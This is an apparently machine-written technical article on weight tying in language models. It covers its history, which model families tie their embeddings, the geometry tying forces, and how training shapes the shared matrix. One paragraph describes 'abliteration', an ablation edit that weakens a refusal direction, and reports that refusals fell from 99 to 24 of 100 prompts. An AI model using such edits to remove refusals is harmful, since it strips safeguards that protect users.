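# Tied and untied embeddings in cross-model studies of output directions

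## What does it mean to tie a model's embeddings, and which models do it?

Language models process text as tokens, the words and fragments of words that a tokenizer splits it into. A model uses one table to turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and, after its last layer, a table to turn the final vector into a score for every token that could come next. Tying the embeddings, also known as weight tying, means using the same table for both steps. A model that learns two separate tables is called untied.

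Whether a model's embeddings are tied matters in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs. A common experiment takes the direction that raises one token's score, removes it from the network's internal vector, and measures what the model can no longer do. That direction comes only from the output table in an untied model, but in a tied model it is also the token's input vector, so the same experiment may remove something different.

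### From token to prediction

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers. They pass a text through a stack of layers and, at every position, predict the next token from the tokens so far. One example is Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model (anyone may download its parameters) from Alibaba's Qwen team. Its tokenizer distinguishes 151,669 tokens, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Qwen's published configuration file lists 36 layers and internal vectors of 4,096 coordinates. Given the text "The cat", the model has to predict what follows.

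The input matrix E has a row for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary and a column for each of the d coordinates. The token "cat" has a number that identifies its row, e_cat. This row is the token's input embedding, and it is the same in every sentence that contains "cat".

That row becomes the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each text position to which every layer adds its output. A layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position by itself. Neither part overwrites the vector. After L layers it is a sum,

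h = e_cat + a_1 + m_1 + … + a_L + m_L

where a_i and m_i are what the attention and feed-forward parts of layer i have added. The original row is still one of the terms at the end, although later terms may cancel it. (GPT-2 also adds a vector for the position at the start; newer models mostly handle position inside attention.)

Before the model scores any tokens it rescales h. This is the final normalization. In many recent models it takes a form called RMSNorm, which Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, write in essentially this way:

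norm(h) = g ⊙ h / r, with r = √(‖h‖²/d + ε)

Here r is roughly the typical size of a coordinate of h, and the tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. The gain g contains a learned multiplier for each coordinate, and ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate.

The unembedding matrix U, which has the same shape as E, then produces a score, or logit, for each token. The logit of token t is the dot product of u_t, the row of U for that token, with the normalized vector, z_t = u_t · norm(h). The softmax function turns the V logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, p_t = exp(z_t) / Σ_s exp(z_s). If "sat" is a likely continuation, training will have made h line up well with u_sat.

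In a tied model, U = E. *Onóna* (Luo, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a new kind of tied output layer, writes out the ordinary tied model in the same stages. E appears twice, first to look up the token the model has read and then to score the tokens it might produce. If "sat" follows "cat", the layers in between have to turn a vector that started as the row for "cat" into one that scores well against the row for "sat" in the same table.

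### Output directions and ablation

The output direction of a token is the direction in the residual stream that raises its logit. Putting the two formulas together gives

z_t = (g ⊙ u_t) · h / r

so for a given r the logit rises fastest when h moves along g ⊙ u_t. Researchers usually multiply the gain into U beforehand, or neglect it, and take u_t itself as the output direction. A push along u_t seldom affects one token only. It changes the logit of any other token s in proportion to u_s · u_t, so tokens with similar rows, such as "cat" and "cats", tend to rise together. And because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, a push that lifts every token equally leaves the probabilities where they were.

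Ablation means removing a component to see what depends on it. To ablate a direction, a researcher scales it to length one, calls it û, and subtracts from the residual stream whatever part of it lies along û:

h′ = h − (h · û) û

Everything at right angles to û is unchanged. The researcher can do this after one layer or every layer, and at one position or every position, or can delete a row of a matrix instead. If performance drops sharply on one task but not on the others, the model probably used the component for that task.

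People also use the method outside research. "Abliteration" is a popular edit that weakens a direction associated with refusing requests. FriendliAI reports that after one such edit, the small model Qwen3.8-4B-Distill refused 24 of 100 test prompts, compared with 99 for the original. Such directions normally come from comparing internal states on different kinds of prompt rather than from a row of U, but the algebra is much the same.

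A mechanism found in one trained model may be partly due to that model's training run, including its tokenizer, data and random starting values. Repeating an ablation on several models helps check this, because an effect that reappears in models with different histories is more likely to be true of language models in general. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) released a suite of 16 models for this kind of research, ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All of them were trained on public data in the same order, and each comes with 154 checkpoints saved during training. For consistency, the suite uses the same design choices at every size, even where a choice was expected to hurt the smaller models.

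When a study is repeated in a different model family, tying may change too. GPT-2 and Pythia are both popular in interpretability research, but GPT-2 ties its embeddings and Pythia does not. Biderman and colleagues left Pythia's matrices untied because earlier work had suggested that this makes interpretability research easier.

### Where tying came from

Two groups independently proposed tying in 2016, when language models were still recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time. Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, observed that the output matrix is also a good set of word vectors, which researchers had been ignoring. They expected similar words to have similar rows in both matrices, because the network should react similarly to synonyms in its input and give similar scores to interchangeable words in its output. (The paper calls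 the input matrix U and the output matrix V.) Mnih and Hinton had shared the matrices in an earlier model but, as Press and Wolf point out, had not explained the choice or tested its effect.

Press and Wolf tested tying on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. Tying cut a large recurrent model from 66 million parameters to 51 million and lowered its test perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 78.4 to 74.3. The tied model did worse on the training text, 48.5 against 37.8, as one would expect if fewer parameters leave less room for memorizing. In English-to-French translation, they shared one matrix among three roles, which cut the model from 168 million parameters to 80 million with no loss of quality.

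Tying failed in Press and Wolf's test on word2vec, a simple method for learning word vectors with no layers between the input and output vectors. The shared vectors agreed much less well with human judgments of word similarity (a correlation of 0.17 on one benchmark, against 0.30 for the ordinary input vectors). Press and Wolf had expected this from an argument by Goldberg and Levy. Words seldom follow themselves, so a word should get a low score when it is also the input. With a shared vector and no layers, that score is the vector's dot product with itself, which is low only if the vector is short. In a language model, the layers between input and output allow the score to be low without a short vector.

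Inan, Khosravi and Socher (2016), in *Tying Word Vectors and Word Classifiers*, reached the same design through theory. They objected that ordinary training treats a word as an input and the same word as an output as unrelated, and counts every wrong answer as equally wrong. They added a term to the training loss that gives partial credit to words whose vectors are close to the correct word's, so "kitten" gets some credit when the answer is "cat". Then they asked what a network would look like if it minimized this term perfectly.

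When the credit is spread thinly over many words, the logits U h must equal E e_t for every training example, where t is the correct next word. If this holds for enough different examples, the columns of U and the columns of E span the same space, so U = E A for some square matrix A. The network can multiply by A in its own layers before the output, so one may as well set U = E and drop the second matrix.

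The derivation assumes zero training loss and uses only the added loss term, whereas current models train on the ordinary loss. Inan and colleagues tested their theory by training a small network on 20,000 words and measuring the distance between the two column spaces, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (at right angles). The distance fell to about 0.06 when they used only the added term, but stayed close to 1 when they used only the ordinary loss. Their argument therefore supports tying as a sensible constraint, but gives no reason to think that an untied model would reach U = E on its own.

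Transformers adopted weight tying from earlier models. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, list GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and Gemma as models that use it. They also describe a move away from tying, especially among models with many billions of parameters. A 2020 study by Chung and others had found that separate matrices improved average performance on a multilingual benchmark, and OLMo 2, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 all include models with separate matrices. It is still unclear whether separate matrices help small models. When Luo and colleagues gave a tied model of 142 million parameters a separate output matrix, it grew to 181 million and finished with a slightly worse validation loss, 2.813 against 2.807. With only one training run for each version, this difference could easily be noise, but the extra 39 million parameters certainly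 did not help much.

### What sharing saves

An untied model spends 2Vd parameters on its two matrices, and tying saves half of that. Whether the saving is large depends on the rest of the network. A standard transformer layer has about 12d² parameters, so with L layers the share of the two matrices in the total is roughly

2V / (2V + 12Ld)

The embeddings' share of the parameters falls quickly as models in a family grow, because depth and width increase while the vocabulary V stays about the same. Pythia-70M has 6 layers and a width of 512, and by Lopardo and colleagues' count its two embedding matrices hold 51.4 million of its 70.4 million parameters, about 73%. Pythia-2.8B has 32 layers and a width of 2,560, and the share is about 9%. Biderman and colleagues' parameter counts for everything outside the embeddings (18.9 million and 2.52 billion) give the same percentages. Tying the embeddings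 would have shrunk Pythia-70M by more than a third and Pythia-2.8B by less than 5%.

The saving also affects the parameter count in a model's name. Pythia-160M has the same architecture and the same number of parameters outside the embeddings as GPT-Neo-125M, an earlier model also from EleutherAI. Nearly all of the difference between "160M" and "125M" comes from Pythia's second matrix. This is one reason Biderman and colleagues recommend counting only the parameters outside the embeddings when comparing sizes.

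Vocabularies have grown since Pythia, which has about 50,000 tokens. For Qwen3-8B, a second matrix adds about 621 million parameters. Training them also takes memory for the optimizer, the procedure that updates the parameters. At the 16 bytes per parameter that Shravan (2026) estimates for a common setup in *Kronecker Embeddings*, the second matrix needs about 10 gigabytes during training. This is manageable for a model of 8 billion parameters, but it is a good reason to tie the embeddings of a model meant to run on a phone.

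### Which models are tied

The quickest way to check whether a model's embeddings are tied is to look in the configuration file that comes with its weights. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, the setting is called tie_word_embeddings. It is true in Hugging Face's *OLMo-1B-hf / config.json* and false in Hugging Face's *OLMo-1B-0724-SFT-hf / config.json*, which belongs to a fine-tuned version of a model released five months later. For Meta's small Llama models, the same information is in the code that builds them. PyTorch's *llama3_2_1b* and *llama3_2_3b* both default to tied embeddings.

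If a configuration file lacks the line, the Hugging Face software treats the model as tied. Liu and colleagues found such files when they examined 291 model repositories in October 2026, looking for input embeddings that had shrunk almost to nothing. Where the line was missing, they counted a model as tied only if its weight files held no separate output matrix. In total, 101 repositories were tied and 190 were untied. They started with the most downloaded text models on Hugging Face and added some less common architectures, so the proportion reflects what people download more than what developers build. Many of the Llama and Gemma entries are copies that third parties uploaded.

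*Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest Gemma models, which range from 2.3 to 31 billion parameters. According to documentation from Facebook Research, three of them, including the largest, have tied embeddings.

| Family | Models | Embeddings | Checked against |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | base, medium, large | tied | Liu and colleagues |
| GPT-Neo | 125M, 2.7B | tied | Liu and colleagues; Lopardo and colleagues |
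| Pythia | 70M to 12B | untied | Biderman and colleagues |
| OLMo | OLMo-1B (February 2024) | tied | configuration file, Hugging Face |
| OLMo | OLMo-1B-0724 (July 2024) | untied | Lopardo and colleagues; file of a fine-tuned version, Hugging Face |
| OLMo 2 | 1B, 7B | untied | Liu and colleagues |
| OLMo 3 | 7B | untied | Liu and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | untied | Liu and colleagues |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | tied | PyTorch |
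| Llama 3.2 | 3B | tied | PyTorch |
| Gemma 2 | 2B, 9B | tied | Liu and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 | 1B, 4B | tied | Liu and colleagues |
| Gemma 4 (2026) | E4B, 26B-A4B, 31B | tied | Facebook Research |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B | tied | *Qwen3 Technical Report* |
| Qwen3 | 8B, 14B, 32B | untied | *Qwen3 Technical Report* |
| Qwen3.8 (2026) | 27B (modified copy), Flash-Next | untied | Liu and colleagues |

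Models in the same family can differ in whether their embeddings are tied. "We replicated the result in Llama" could refer to a tied model with 3 billion parameters or an untied one with 8 billion, and Qwen3 switches from tied to untied between 4 and 8 billion. Within these families, comparing tied with untied models also means comparing small models with large ones. Across families, size alone doesn't predict tying. Gemma 4 is tied at 31 billion parameters and IBM's Granite 3.3 at 8 billion, while OLMo 2 is untied at 1 billion and the smallest Pythia at 14 million.

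A model derived from another doesn't always keep its tied or untied embeddings. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B is untied in Liu and colleagues' list, although Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the model DeepSeek started from, is tied. Once software has saved a shared matrix as two copies, further training can make them differ. Models with similar names can also differ. Qwen released Qwen3.8-27B on August 14, 2026, and the copy that Liu and colleagues examined is untied. Qwen3.8-4B-Distill, the model in the refusal example, is tied. Another developer, Empero, trained it to imitate a large Qwen3.8 model but gave it the architecture of the older Qwen3.5-4B.

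Even a correct "tied" or "untied" label omits some details that matter in an ablation study. Gemma 4 smoothly caps its final logits between −30 and 30, so a push along an output direction has less effect as the logit nears either limit. According to Google's documentation, its two smallest versions, E2B and E4B, also have a small separate embedding for each token at every layer. Token identity therefore enters these models through the per-layer tables as well as the shared matrix E, and editing a token's row in E doesn't change those tables.

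## Which geometric facts does a shared matrix force?

Some consequences of sharing the matrix hold regardless of what the model has learned. They are easiest to see on the direct path, which skips every layer between the input embedding and the unembedding.

### Scores on the direct path

Suppose the current token is s, and leave out the layers and the final normalization for now. The residual stream is then just e_s, and the logit of t as the next token is e_s · u_t. The scores for all pairs of tokens form a table with V rows and V columns,

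M = E Uᵀ, with entries M_st = e_s · u_t

where Uᵀ is U with its rows turned into columns. Row s contains the scores of everything that could follow s. In a tied model U = E, so M = E Eᵀ and M_st = e_s · e_t.

A dot product is the same in either order, so this table is symmetric and gives "York" after "New" the same score as "New" after "York". This is one reason Neel Nanda dislikes tying. His example in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* is that "The" often follows a full stop but is hardly ever followed by one.

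Each diagonal entry of the table, M_ss, is the score of token s as its own successor. It equals e_s · e_s, the squared length of the token's vector, so it can't be negative. The other entries can be negative, and they are lower on average, because the mean of the diagonal exceeds the mean of the whole table by the average squared distance of the vectors from their mean. In this sense the direct path favours repeating the current token. A different token t can still have a higher score than s as the successor of s, if e_t is long and points in a similar direction to e_s. But their shared score, M_st, can't exceed both M_ss and M_tt, because ‖e_s − e_t‖² is never negative and therefore M_ss + M_tt ≥ 2M_st.

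### Three tokens in two dimensions

This example uses a vocabulary of "in", "New" and "York", with input vectors (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 3). The tied scores below are the dot products of these vectors with each other. The untied scores use the same input vectors with separate output vectors, (−3, 2) for "in", (2, −3) for "New" and (1, 0) for "York".

| Current token | Tied scores for "in", "New", "York" | Untied scores for "in", "New", "York" |
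|---|---|---|
| "in" | 1, 1, 0 | −3, 2, 1 |
| "New" | 1, 2, 3 | −1, −1, 1 |
| "York" | 0, 3, 9 | 6, −9, 0 |

The tied model predicts "York" after "New" with a probability of 0.67. This requires a long vector for "York", which also gives "York" a score of 9 after itself. After producing "York", the model therefore predicts "York" again with a probability above 0.99.

The untied model avoids this problem. It scores "New" highest after "in", "York" highest after "New", and "in" highest after "York". It gives "York" after "New" a score of 1 and "New" after "York" a score of −9, and none of its diagonal entries is positive.

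### The zero-layer limit

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) begins with the zero-layer transformer, a model consisting only of the direct path. Such a model sees only the current token, so the best it can do is approximate bigram statistics, the probability of each token given the one before it. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) credit Elhage and colleagues with showing that a tied zero-layer model can't match these statistics perfectly for natural language.

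The symmetry of the scores doesn't quite prove this, because softmax divides each row by its own total. In the example "York" follows "New" with a probability of 0.67 and "New" follows "York" with a probability of 0.002, although both scores are 3. A proof has to combine probabilities so that the totals cancel. One way is to go around three tokens a, b and c in both directions. In a tied zero-layer model,

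P(b|a) P(c|b) P(a|c) = P(c|a) P(b|c) P(a|b)

because both sides contain the same three scores and the same three totals. English doesn't obey this. "In New", "New York" and "York in" are all common, while "York New" and "New in" are rare. A condition on pairs follows from the inequality above:

P(a|a) P(b|b) ≥ P(b|a) P(a|b)

English breaks this one too, since words seldom repeat but many pairs occur in both orders, such as "that is" and "is that". Longer vectors with more coordinates don't help, and neither does a separate learned bias for each output token, because it cancels as well. (An untied zero-layer model may also fall short, as d is much smaller than V, but there more coordinates do help.)

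The pair condition offers a simple way to interpret a result about models that do have a layer. In *Attention with Markov*, Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences of zeros and ones, where a 0 is followed by a 1 with probability p and a 1 by a 0 with probability q. For these data, the condition is (1 − p)(1 − q) ≥ pq, or p + q ≤ 1. Makkuva and colleagues found the same boundary for a tied model with one layer and no normalization. When p + q is above 1, so that the symbols tend to alternate, they proved that the tied model has a bad local minimum, where no small change to the parameters improves the model although a better setting exists elsewhere. At this minimum, the shared vector is zero, and the model ignores its input and predicts the overall frequency of each symbol.

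With p = 0.5 and q = 0.8, training the tied model ended at that point. An untied model learned the right probabilities, because in its larger parameter space the same point is a saddle, from which the loss can still decrease. Makkuva and colleagues also proved that the tied model has an exact solution for every p and q, so tying only made the solution harder to find. With two or more layers, training reached the solution whether or not the model was tied.

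In a full-size model the direct path is one term in a long sum. Elhage and colleagues suggest that it often covers pairs that general grammar doesn't predict, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". The layers add other terms, which can outweigh both the symmetry and the preference for repeats. Word2vec lacked these layers in Press and Wolf's failed test. McDougall and colleagues wondered if some attention heads in GPT-2 form partly to counter the preference for repeats. These heads lower the score of a token that the model is about to copy from earlier in the text. They called the idea speculative, since such heads also appear in untied models, where there is no forced preference to cancel. They also observed that function words like "of" and "the" have shorter output vectors than average in GPT-2 small, so their diagonal entries are small. Training determines the size of the diagonal entries,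 while tying fixes only their sign.

One forced fact does apply after any number of layers. The difference between two logits in a tied model is

z_s − z_t = (e_s − e_t) · norm(h)

so if two tokens have nearly the same input vector, they must get nearly the same score in every context. Bertolotti and Cazzola, in *By Tying Embeddings You Are Assuming the Distributional Hypothesis*, trace tying to the assumption that tokens with similar meanings also appear in similar contexts, much as Press and Wolf argued. But two tokens can be similar as outputs and still differ as inputs. "A" and "an" appear in much the same places, but after "an" the model should expect a vowel. An untied model can keep their output vectors close together and their input vectors far apart. A tied model has one distance for both.

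### What normalization changes

With the final normalization back in place, the direct-path score becomes

M_st = (g ⊙ e_t) · e_s / r_s

where r_s is the typical size of a coordinate of e_s. Dividing by r_s rescales a whole row of the table. If all gains are 1 in the three-token example, "York" after "New" still scores 3, but "New" after "York" drops to 1.4 because the vector for "York" is longer. The rule about going around three tokens then no longer holds exactly, whereas the pair condition survives as long as the gains are equal and positive. In a model with layers, r comes from the whole residual stream, so it depends on the text. It is the same for every candidate token at a given position, and therefore makes the probabilities sharper or flatter without changing their order.

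The gain has a different effect: it turns the output direction away from the input vector. If e_t = (1, 1) and g = (1, 3), the output direction g ⊙ e_t is (1, 3), and its cosine with e_t is

(1·1 + 1·3) / (√2 · √10) = 0.894

which is an angle of about 27 degrees. "The output direction is the input embedding" is therefore exact in a tied model only if the gain is the same for every coordinate that the token uses. There is a limit to the turning if all gains are positive. When the largest gain is k times the smallest, the cosine can't fall below 2√k / (1 + k), which is 0.87 for k = 3, 0.57 for k = 10 and 0.20 for k = 100. So the two directions always share a component, but with very uneven gains it may be small. A negative gain removes even this guarantee, and could make a token's score for itself negative.

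GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, an older form of normalization that Nanda divides into four steps: subtract the mean of the coordinates, divide by their standard deviation, multiply by the gain, and add a learned bias vector b. The first step removes the component of h along (1, 1, …, 1), so the output direction becomes g ⊙ u_t with the mean of its coordinates subtracted from each one. For the vector above, (1, 3) becomes (−1, 1), which is at right angles to the input vector (1, 1). This is an extreme case, because (1, 1) lies entirely along the removed direction. In a real model, subtracting the mean removes one dimension out of hundreds or thousands and normally moves the output direction much less.

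Centring can also break the symmetry of the direct path when the gains are unequal. With g = (1, 3) again and two tokens with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the second token scores −3 after the first under LayerNorm, and the first scores −1 after the second. The bias b adds a fixed amount, u_t · b, to the logit of token t in every context, without turning any direction.

Gemma models also multiply each row of E by √d when they look it up, a factor of 48 for the 2,304 coordinates of Gemma 2 2B. Every row gets the same factor, so the scaling affects neither the cosines nor the symmetry. It does change the size of the token's own vector relative to what the layers add, and so how much the direct path contributes to the final sum.

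### Adding one vector to every row

An untied model's output rows aren't fully determined by its predictions. Add any vector v to every row of U, and each logit becomes

(u_t + v) · norm(h) = z_t + v · norm(h)

The extra term is the same for every token, so the probabilities do not change. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) states this as a formal proposition for the usual choice of v, which makes the rows average to zero. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, rely on this invariance when they assume, without loss of generality, that a model's output vectors have mean zero.

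In an untied model, adding the same vector v to every row of U leaves the predictions unchanged but can change the angle between a token's input vector e_t and its output vector u_t. If v is a large enough multiple of e_t, the cosine between e_t and u_t can be made arbitrarily close to 1. A cosine from an untied model therefore means little unless the researcher also says how the rows were centred. Differences such as u_t − u_s avoid the problem because v cancels.

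A tied model doesn't have this freedom, since the same change also shifts every input vector. In the three-token example, adding (0, −1) to the output rows alone lowers the scores after "New" from 1, 2 and 3 to 0, 1 and 2, but the probability of "York" stays at 0.67. If the matrix is shared, the input vector for "New" also changes, from (1, 1) to (1, 0). The scores become 1, 1 and 0, and the probability of "York" falls to 0.16. In a deeper model, the first layer would receive a shifted vector for every input token.

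A researcher can still centre a separate copy of the shared matrix and use it only for output. The two copies then differ, sometimes by a lot. The mean of the three example vectors is (2/3, 4/3), so the centred output vector for "New" is (1/3, −1/3), at right angles to its input vector (1, 1). This is because a push along (1, 1) raises the three logits by 1, 2 and 3. "York" gains more than the average, while "New" gains exactly the average and so does not rise relative to it.

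This matters in practice because common software does the centring. *transformer lens.HookedTransformer*, a documentation page for the interpretability library TransformerLens, describes one function that centres the unembedding and another that centres the input embedding and other weights that write to the residual stream. The second function subtracts from each vector the mean of its coordinates, which LayerNorm would remove anyway. McDougall and colleagues ran their experiments with all such options switched on. Centring doesn't change GPT-2's predictions, but the model's two matrices no longer match entry by entry, so someone who compared them could mistake it for an untied model.

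The invariance fails if a model caps its logits. Gemma 2 replaces each logit l with c · tanh(l/c), and *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) gives 30 as the default for c. With c = 30, logits of 10 and 0 are 9.6 apart after capping. Adding 20 to both before capping reduces the gap to 5.4, so the probabilities change.

Common shifts also arise during training. For one prediction, the gradient of the loss with respect to u_t is (p_t − 1) norm(h) if t is the correct token and p_t norm(h) if it isn't. These gradients sum to zero over the vocabulary, so plain gradient descent never moves the mean output row. Adam, the usual optimizer, rescales each coordinate's update separately, so its updates need not sum to zero, as *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) pointed out. In an untied model the resulting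 drift doesn't affect the predictions, apart from rounding errors when the logits grow very large. In a tied model it also shifts the input embeddings.

To prevent such errors, Stollenwerk and colleagues subtracted the mean output row after every training step. They trained tied and untied models of 16 to 221 million parameters and found that centring made training about equally stable in both cases. A tied network can evidently adapt to shifted inputs during training, but this doesn't show that shifting the shared matrix of a finished model is safe.

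### Pseudo-inverse tying

Sharing one matrix is not the only way to link the two roles. Gu, Aleti and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Weight Tying*, propose pseudo-inverse tying, in which both matrices come from a common table Z with one row z_t per token. In the notation used here,

E = Z T⁻¹ and U = Z T

where T is a learned d × d matrix that stretches space by positive factors along perpendicular axes. The columns of Z have length one and are at right angles to each other, so ZᵀZ is the identity matrix I, and therefore

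Uᵀ E = T Zᵀ Z T⁻¹ = I

This means that scoring a vector against every token loses no information. Multiplying each token's input embedding by the vector's logit for that token, then adding up the results over all V tokens, gives back the original vector. Ordinary tying has this property only if the columns of E are perpendicular and of length one.

A token's input and output vectors can now point in different directions. If z_t points along (1, 1) and T doubles the second coordinate, the output vector points along (1, 2) and the input vector along (2, 1), with a cosine of 0.8. But the direct-path table is

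E Uᵀ = Z T⁻¹ T Zᵀ = Z Zᵀ

which is symmetric and has no negative entries on its diagonal. Without the final normalization, the zero-layer limit therefore applies to pseudo-inverse tying as well. To escape it, a model needs output vectors that it can learn independently of the input vectors.

Gu and colleagues compared their method with ordinary tying in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. Their method usually helped when they continued training existing models. Granite4-350M-Base ended with a training loss of 2.76, compared with 3.48 under ordinary tying, though a 590-million-parameter model did worse with their method. When they trained from scratch, their method did worse at all three sizes, and the smallest model's loss was 3.92, compared with 2.88 under ordinary tying. By default they froze Z after initialization, so a model trained from scratch kept its random token vectors and could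 learn only the stretching T. This alone might explain the poor results.

They also report that the input and output geometries of ordinary tied models differ, with cosine distances of up to 0.12. But by their own definition, both geometries come from the same matrix in a tied model, so the distance should be exactly zero. Until someone explains the discrepancy, these numbers aren't good evidence that the two geometries can differ in a tied model.

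## What does training add to the geometry of tied and untied models?

Sharing a matrix makes a token's input and output vectors identical, but it doesn't determine what the shared vectors look like. They could resemble an untied model's input vectors, its output vectors, or neither. In the models researchers have measured, they look more like the output vectors.

### Comparing a tied matrix with an untied pair

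Lopardo and colleagues compared three pairs of models, none of which differs only in tying. OLMo-1B (tied) and OLMo-1B-0724 (untied) share an architecture but were trained on different versions of Dolma, a public text dataset. GPT-Neo-2.7B (tied) and Pythia-2.8B (untied) were both trained on the Pile, another public text dataset. Qwen3-4B (tied) and Qwen3-8B (untied) differ in size.

Two separately trained models need not use the same coordinates for the same purpose, so the cosine between their vectors for "cat" can be close to zero even if both models arrange their tokens in the same way. For the OLMo and GPT-Neo/Pythia pairs, Lopardo and colleagues therefore fitted a map from one matrix to the other before averaging the cosines over all tokens. One map could only rotate or reflect the matrix, which preserves every length and angle. Another could be any linear map, so it could also stretch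 and shear the matrix. For comparison, they also calculated the cosines without a map.

| Matrices compared | No map | Rotation | Any linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo untied input and OLMo untied output | 0.012 | 0.440 | 0.574 |
| OLMo untied output and OLMo tied | 0.014 | 0.669 | 0.719 |
| OLMo untied input and OLMo tied | 0.001 | 0.420 | 0.525 |
| Pythia input and Pythia output | −0.001 | 0.456 | 0.518 |
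| Pythia output and GPT-Neo tied | 0.001 | 0.507 | 0.637 |
| Pythia input and GPT-Neo tied | 0.000 | 0.376 | 0.507 |

In both pairs, the tied matrix is closer to the untied output matrix than to the untied input matrix, whichever map is used. A linear map has millions of adjustable numbers, so it makes even unrelated matrices look somewhat alike. For two random matrices, the expected cosine is about √(d/V), where d is the width and V is the number of tokens. This is 0.20 for OLMo-1B, which has a width of 2,048 and roughly 50,000 tokens. All the figures in the last column are well above this, so even the input and output matrices of an untied model share a good deal of structure.

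For ablation, the relevant cosines are those computed without a map between a model's two matrices, because both matrices connect to the same residual stream and their directions can be compared directly. The mean cosine between a token's input and output vectors is 0.012 in the untied OLMo model and −0.001 in Pythia. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) also found that the two vectors are largely at right angles in several other untied models. Removing a typical token's output direction u_t from the residual stream of such a model therefore leaves its input direction e_t almost intact, whereas in a tied model the two directions differ only through the final normalization. An average near zero could still hide individual tokens with a large overlap, and adding a common vector to all output rows would change the cosines.

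Lopardo and colleagues couldn't compare the Qwen3 models row by row because their widths differ, so they counted how many of each token's ten nearest neighbours two matrices had in common. The tied Qwen3-4B matrix shares 71% of its neighbours with the output matrix of Qwen3-8B and 37% with the input matrix. For OLMo the figures are 73% and 50%. For GPT-Neo and Pythia they are 41% and 37%, while Pythia's own input and output matrices share 61%. In that pair, a token's neighbours evidently depend more on which model a matrix comes from than on whether it is used for input or output. The two models also have different vocabularies, and the comparison covers only the 36,938 tokens they have in common.

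### Why the shared matrix becomes output-like

The input and output roles produce very different gradients. Each prediction produces a gradient for every row of the output matrix, but a row of the input matrix gets a gradient only when its token occurs in the text. That gradient also passes back through all the layers first.

In untied models, the output matrix changes faster than the input matrix. Lopardo and colleagues measured this by the cosine between each row and its random starting value. After 20,000 training steps, the average cosine for the untied OLMo-1B was 0.56 in the output matrix and 0.87 in the input matrix. For an untied OLMo model with 7 billion parameters, the averages were 0.38 and 0.75 after 50,000 steps. The input matrix can catch up later. By the end of training, Pythia-1B had reached 0.21 for output and 0.32 for input.

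Lopardo and colleagues then trained a tied OLMo-1B from scratch and recorded the input-side and output-side gradients separately before they were added. Over the first 1,000 steps, the output side supplied about 70% of the total, measured by gradient length. After 10,000 steps, nearly all rows of the untied input matrix still had lengths between 0.8 and 1.0. In the tied matrix and the untied output matrix, by contrast, row length rose with token frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences, then fell for the most common tokens.

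To test whether the imbalance causes the resemblance, they trained a second tied model with the input gradients multiplied by five and stopped both models at 10,000 steps. The tied matrix's cosine with the untied input matrix rose from 0.216 to 0.222, and its cosine with the untied output matrix fell from 0.384 to 0.369. Both changes are in the expected direction but tiny for a fivefold increase. If the original split of 30 to 70 had persisted, the increase would have raised the input side's share to about 68%, yet the tied matrix still resembled the output matrix much more than the input matrix. Gradient size therefore seems to explain only a small part of the resemblance.

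Similarity to the untied input matrix also can't change much this early in training. Two random tables of this size have a cosine of about 0.17 after a fitted rotation. In a shorter run of 1,000 steps, the tied models had a cosine of 0.172 to 0.173 with the untied input matrix, no better than chance, because that matrix was still close to its random start and had hardly any structure to share. Lopardo and colleagues also ran each setting only once, so a shift of 0.006 could be noise. The resemblance itself is better supported, since it appears in three model families.

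### Early layers and the tuned lens

A matrix suited to output might give the early layers poor vectors to work with. Lopardo and colleagues looked for this with the tuned lens, a method for turning the residual stream after any layer into a prediction. For layer i, a researcher trains a matrix A_i and a vector b_i so that the logits

U norm(A_i h_i + b_i)

match the model's final prediction as closely as possible, where h_i is the residual stream after that layer. An older method, the logit lens, applies U and the normalization directly to h_i. The tuned lens adds a translation because the early layers may store information in different directions from the last one. The remaining mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p log₂(p/q), where p is usually the final prediction and q the prediction from the lens. It is zero if the two are identical.

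At the input layer, before any attention or feed-forward computation, the mismatch was about 9.2 bits for the tied OLMo model and 7.0 bits for the untied one. The gap persisted through the early layers and then narrowed. The tied model's mismatch exceeded the untied model's by more in the other pairs, with 17 bits for GPT-Neo against 7 for Pythia, and 25 bits for Qwen3-4B against 12 for Qwen3-8B. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that the first layers of a tied model contribute less effectively to its prediction.

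The larger figures are questionable. Any lens can achieve a divergence of at most log₂ V by ignoring h_i and giving every token the same probability. That limit is 17.2 bits for Qwen3's vocabulary and 15.6 for GPT-Neo's. Under the usual definition of the divergence, a trained lens that scores 25 bits does worse than a uniform guess, so its training had probably not converged. All the lenses within a pair got the same number of training steps, so part of the gap may reflect how quickly each lens learned. The OLMo figures are below the limit and are better evidence of a real difference, but Lopardo and colleagues acknowledge that later layers may compensate for it.

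### Are tied embeddings more crowded?

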